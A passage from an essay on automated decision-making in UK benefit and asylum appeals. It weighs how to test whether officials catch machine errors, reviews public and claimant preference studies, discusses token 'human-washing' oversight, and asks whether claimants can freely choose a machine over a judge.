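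A tribunal can count how often officials change the machine's drafts, but that count shows little about how well they catch errors unless the tribunal also knows how many drafts were wrong. Suppose a machine drafts 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and officials change 20. Even if every change corrects an error, 60 wrong decisions go out. If the machine had made only 20 mistakes, the same 20 changes could mean that officials had caught them all.

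A tribunal could test whether officials catch errors by altering the drafts in 50 closed cases so that each contains a serious mistake, then mixing them into the training files that officials have to review. If officials catch only 10 of the 50, the tribunal can expect them to miss about four-fifths of similar mistakes in real cases, or 64 of the 80. The results of appeals against officials' decisions would help too, but Tuckett found that the Home Office's new computer system had left it unable to tell its caseworkers how such appeals turned out.

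Most of these conditions take time, which reduces the time the machine was supposed to save. A judge who reads everything and forms her own view first gains little from a machine's recommendation, but the machine can still save her hours of typing, finding the right page and checking her draft for gaps. Governments that want to save more time than that will be cutting the time judges spend judging each case. They should then call the result an automated decision and give the appellant whatever rights he has against one.

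## What do people who face such decisions prefer?

Some appellants might prefer a machine even to a judge who read the whole file and formed her own view. Huq suspected this of people who dread exposing their failings to a stranger. Surveys and experiments could test his guess, but in most of them researchers have asked members of the public about imagined cases. Few have asked benefit claimants, and fewer still have asked people seeking asylum.

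### John Smith loses his case

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,710 people read about a man who loses a legal case. Depending on the version, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail until his trial, or receives the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. Every version described the decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

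On average, participants rated the algorithm's fairness 0.47 points lower than the human's. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did an understandable decision. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, covered only the bail case. The gap between human and machine was 0.58 points, and a hearing and an understandable decision again added just under 0.3 each. Participants rated a machine that offered both about as fair as a judge who offered neither.

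That comparison is of little use to a PIP claimant, because her tribunal already gives her a hearing and reasons. If a machine replaced the panel and also gave her both, the gap would remain. The result matters more for the DWP's internal review, which officials often carry out from documents alone, or for an asylum adjudicator who decides without a hearing.

At his hearing before the machine, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. People thought this fairer than no hearing at all, though I would have expected them to find it pointless.

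Chen and colleagues also tried to explain the gap. Only about 2% of it came from a belief that John had less chance to put his arguments, and 12% from a belief that the machine understood his perspective less well. Doubts about the machine's thoroughness accounted for 27%, and doubts about its accuracy for 29%. These figures depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can verify, and they leave part of the gap unexplained, but they suggest that people mainly worry that the machine will get the case wrong. A government could ease that worry for some benefit decisions by publishing good test results, but it would struggle to do so for asylum, where nobody can establish which decisions were right.

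*For Me or Against Me?* reports nearly the opposite result. In its six experiments on decisions within organisations, people thought AI fairer than a human when the decision was unfavourable, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. The results may conflict because a refusal from a person can feel like a personal slight, which matters less to someone reading about a refusal than to the person refused. If so, experiments with bystanders exaggerate how much appellants would mind a machine. A rule allowing only people to refuse appeals, however well justified, would then require a person for the decisions where appellants mind machines least.

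### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

A fairness rating is weak evidence of whether people feel that a machine has demeaned them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, considered asking whether people had been able to express their views and feelings, but dropped such questions after early tests. Participants found them hard to interpret, partly because the cases were imaginary and partly because the questions seemed to make sense only for human decision-makers.

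Researchers interviewed 19 people in a small British city about decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. One complained that a prediction was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", and another that there was "no sense of negotiation". Most of them had degrees, and the interviews did not cover decisions by the state.

Much of their objection was to judging someone by other people's records. One participant accepted that a man with existing debts was refused a loan, because his own past showed that he couldn't repay. Their objection therefore applies to statistical prediction but not to every kind of machine.

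Some participants also found a refusal easier to accept if the explanation told the person what to do differently, such as earn £2,000 more. That kind of explanation can't help an asylum appellant, who can't change what the police did to him.

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw only one style of explanation, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decision was. The style did matter when another 65 people compared four styles for the same case. An appellant normally gets one refusal letter and has nothing to compare it with, so a tribunal shouldn't expect a better style of explanation to make a machine's refusal feel much fairer.

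### Do people mind more when the stakes are higher?

Some people say they prefer a human to decide. One participant in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which concerned loans, thought it unfair to automate "anything that greatly affects an individual's life". Other participants approved of the machine because it applied the same rules to everybody.

The effect is harder to find in experiments. In John's case, the gap between human and machine was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. Supporters of the stakes-based split would predict that order, but differences of this size could easily be chance. The experiment can't rule out a much larger effect either.

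*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 56% of people found it unacceptable to use algorithms to assess criminals for parole, and 57% to screen job applicants' CVs. The figures are almost the same, although most people would consider losing their liberty worse than losing a job application. The review also describes a 2018 experiment in which the type of task mattered. People judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. These findings fit better with dividing appeals between people and machines by the kind of question each appeal raises than by how much the appellant could lose.

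*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment on the use of AI in taxes, benefit claims and bail, though not in appeals. In it, 1,201 members of the public read short descriptions of how the state handles these tasks. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it and explained its advantages. The AI versions raised trust in government by half a point, but they also raised people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Both effects appeared in all three areas.

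The favourable description of AI may partly explain the increase in trust. A warning that AI decisions might be difficult to challenge reversed that increase, lowering trust below its level for human officials and raising the sense of lost control to 5.36. People evidently care about being able to contest a decision, even when they expect the system to be efficient.

On the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Lenka Dražanová describes a survey experiment in five countries in which people did not consistently prefer automated border checks to human guards. The respondents were citizens judging how states should treat travellers, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an asylum seeker would want.

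### Asking claimants and asylum seekers

People who claim benefits are warier of machines than people who don't, though the difference is modest. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*. The first survey asked 987 Americans to compare officials who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI system that saved between one and six weeks but wrongly refused more people. On average, respondents would accept a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals for each week saved.

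About a fifth of the sample claimed welfare. They were less willing than the rest to use the AI in all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was 5.7 points in a British survey of 1,462 people, about half of them on Universal Credit. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, the British respondents' average willingness to use it was 45.4, a slight preference for officials on a scale where 50 would mean no preference.

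The third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave wrongful refusals about the same weight, but claimants gave waiting time only half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is a problem for anyone who defends automation on behalf of people waiting for a decision. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept AI, by 4.2 points in Britain, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing claimants, or having once claimed another benefit, didn't noticeably improve their guesses. Lord Briggs would leave the choice between judges and machines to taxpayers, but most of them may be wrong about what claimants want.

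Telling some British participants that people could seek redress for an unfair refusal did not measurably change their preferences. A right to appeal to a judge may not make claimants more comfortable with a machine's first decision, even if it is an excellent safeguard.

The participants had time for paid online surveys, and the British claimants were already receiving Universal Credit. Someone with no income and an appeal pending might care much more about speed. The two larger surveys took place in February and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*).

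There is little experimental evidence on what asylum seekers prefer. *The Hostile Office*, a report by the campaigning organisation Migrants' Rights Network, found that most of the people seeking asylum who worked on its project were content for AI to make the system more efficient or decisions more consistent, but did not want it to make the final decision. A minority opposed using it at any stage. The majority's view is close to the proposal's, though people who join such a project may be more critical of the Home Office than others.

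### Feeling respected and being respected

In the experiments, very little human involvement was enough to satisfy people. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people about decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared, even if the human hardly reviewed the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 264 people.

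A judge who signed 1,000 recommendations at a minute each would therefore probably seem fair to most participants. But she would not have considered any of the appellants' cases, and on the dignity argument the state would have wronged every appellant it refused. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that token oversight may make a bad automated system look legitimate, which they call "human-washing".

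The human's presence closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Some of them may have had more reason to distrust the person who signs, though the experiment doesn't establish that. Still, a tribunal should hesitate to assume that a signature will reassure people who have had bad experiences with officials.

If people can feel respected when nobody has considered their case, their preference for humans or machines cannot prove whether the state owes them a human judge. For example, a claimant might like a friendly chatbot that ignored half of what she wrote.

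Preferences still matter for practical reasons. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and Dong and colleagues warn that distrust of an AI system could stop people from claiming benefits they need. A state that wants to treat people with respect should also consider how they want to be treated.

But their answers may change. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese expects people to accept automated government more as they become familiar with it. He notes that eBay customers who have used its dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Wuttke and colleagues expect that wider use could instead reduce acceptance, by making people more aware of what they can no longer check or reverse. Robodebt shows how that might happen. If a right to a human decision depended on people's unease about automation,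 it would come and go as their experiences changed.

Coglianese also suggests that people who face years of waiting may prefer a machine. That is plausible, but the surveys of claimants don't test it. The trade-off of 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved applies at most to the few weeks that the researchers asked about. Extended to a year, it would justify about 125 extra wrongful refusals for every 100 claims, which is impossible.

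### Can a claimant freely choose a machine?

If an appellant may waive her claim to be heard, the dignity argument would not count against letting a machine decide her appeal, provided she chose the machine freely.

How the state offers the choice matters. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said that people should be able to "opt out from automated systems" where appropriate. Under an opt-out, a claimant who is in hospital when the form arrives gets a machine without choosing it. A tribunal that wants claimants to have a real choice should send her to a judge unless she asks for the machine.

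Differences in wealth make people's choices harder to interpret. Suppose two women with similar PIP appeals can each have a machine's final decision tomorrow or a judge's in ten months, and both believe they have a better chance with the judge. One has savings, so she waits. The other is behind on her rent, so she takes the machine's decision. They may have the same view of machines and choose differently only because one can go longer without the money. If many people chose this way, poorer claimants would get what they believed was the worse decision, and ministers could cite their choices as proof that claimants like automation.

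Pressure alone doesn't make a choice invalid. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die has still consented, and the surgeon hasn't wronged her. But the surgeon didn't cause her illness, whereas the government is largely responsible for the queue and saves money when claimants leave it. The woman who is behind on her rent may be choosing sensibly, and it would be cruel to stop her while the queue lasts, but her consent doesn't excuse the government for the queue.

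Asylum appellants can usually stay in Britain while their appeals are pending, so those with strong cases have reason to want a quick decision, while those with weak ones may prefer to wait. Officials might then treat a request to wait for a judge as a sign of a weak case, which would penalise appellants who only wanted to tell their story to a person. Appellants in detention may accept any procedure that seems likely to end their detention.

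Vos's condition of fully informed consent is also hard to meet here. The appellant would want to know how often the machine wrongly refuses people like him, and nobody can tell him. The same is true of judges, but he doesn't legally have to give up anything to have a judge.

The government could remove most of this pressure by automatically sending the machine's refusals to a judge, provided that the appellant kept her place in the queue and the judge did not know a machine had considered her case. Even someone facing destitution could freely accept that offer, because she would give up nothing. The government would save less, since it would still need judges for everyone the machine turned down. If it offered the quick decision only to claimants who gave up their right to a hearing before a judge, it would be using money it may already owe them to persuade them to give up that right.
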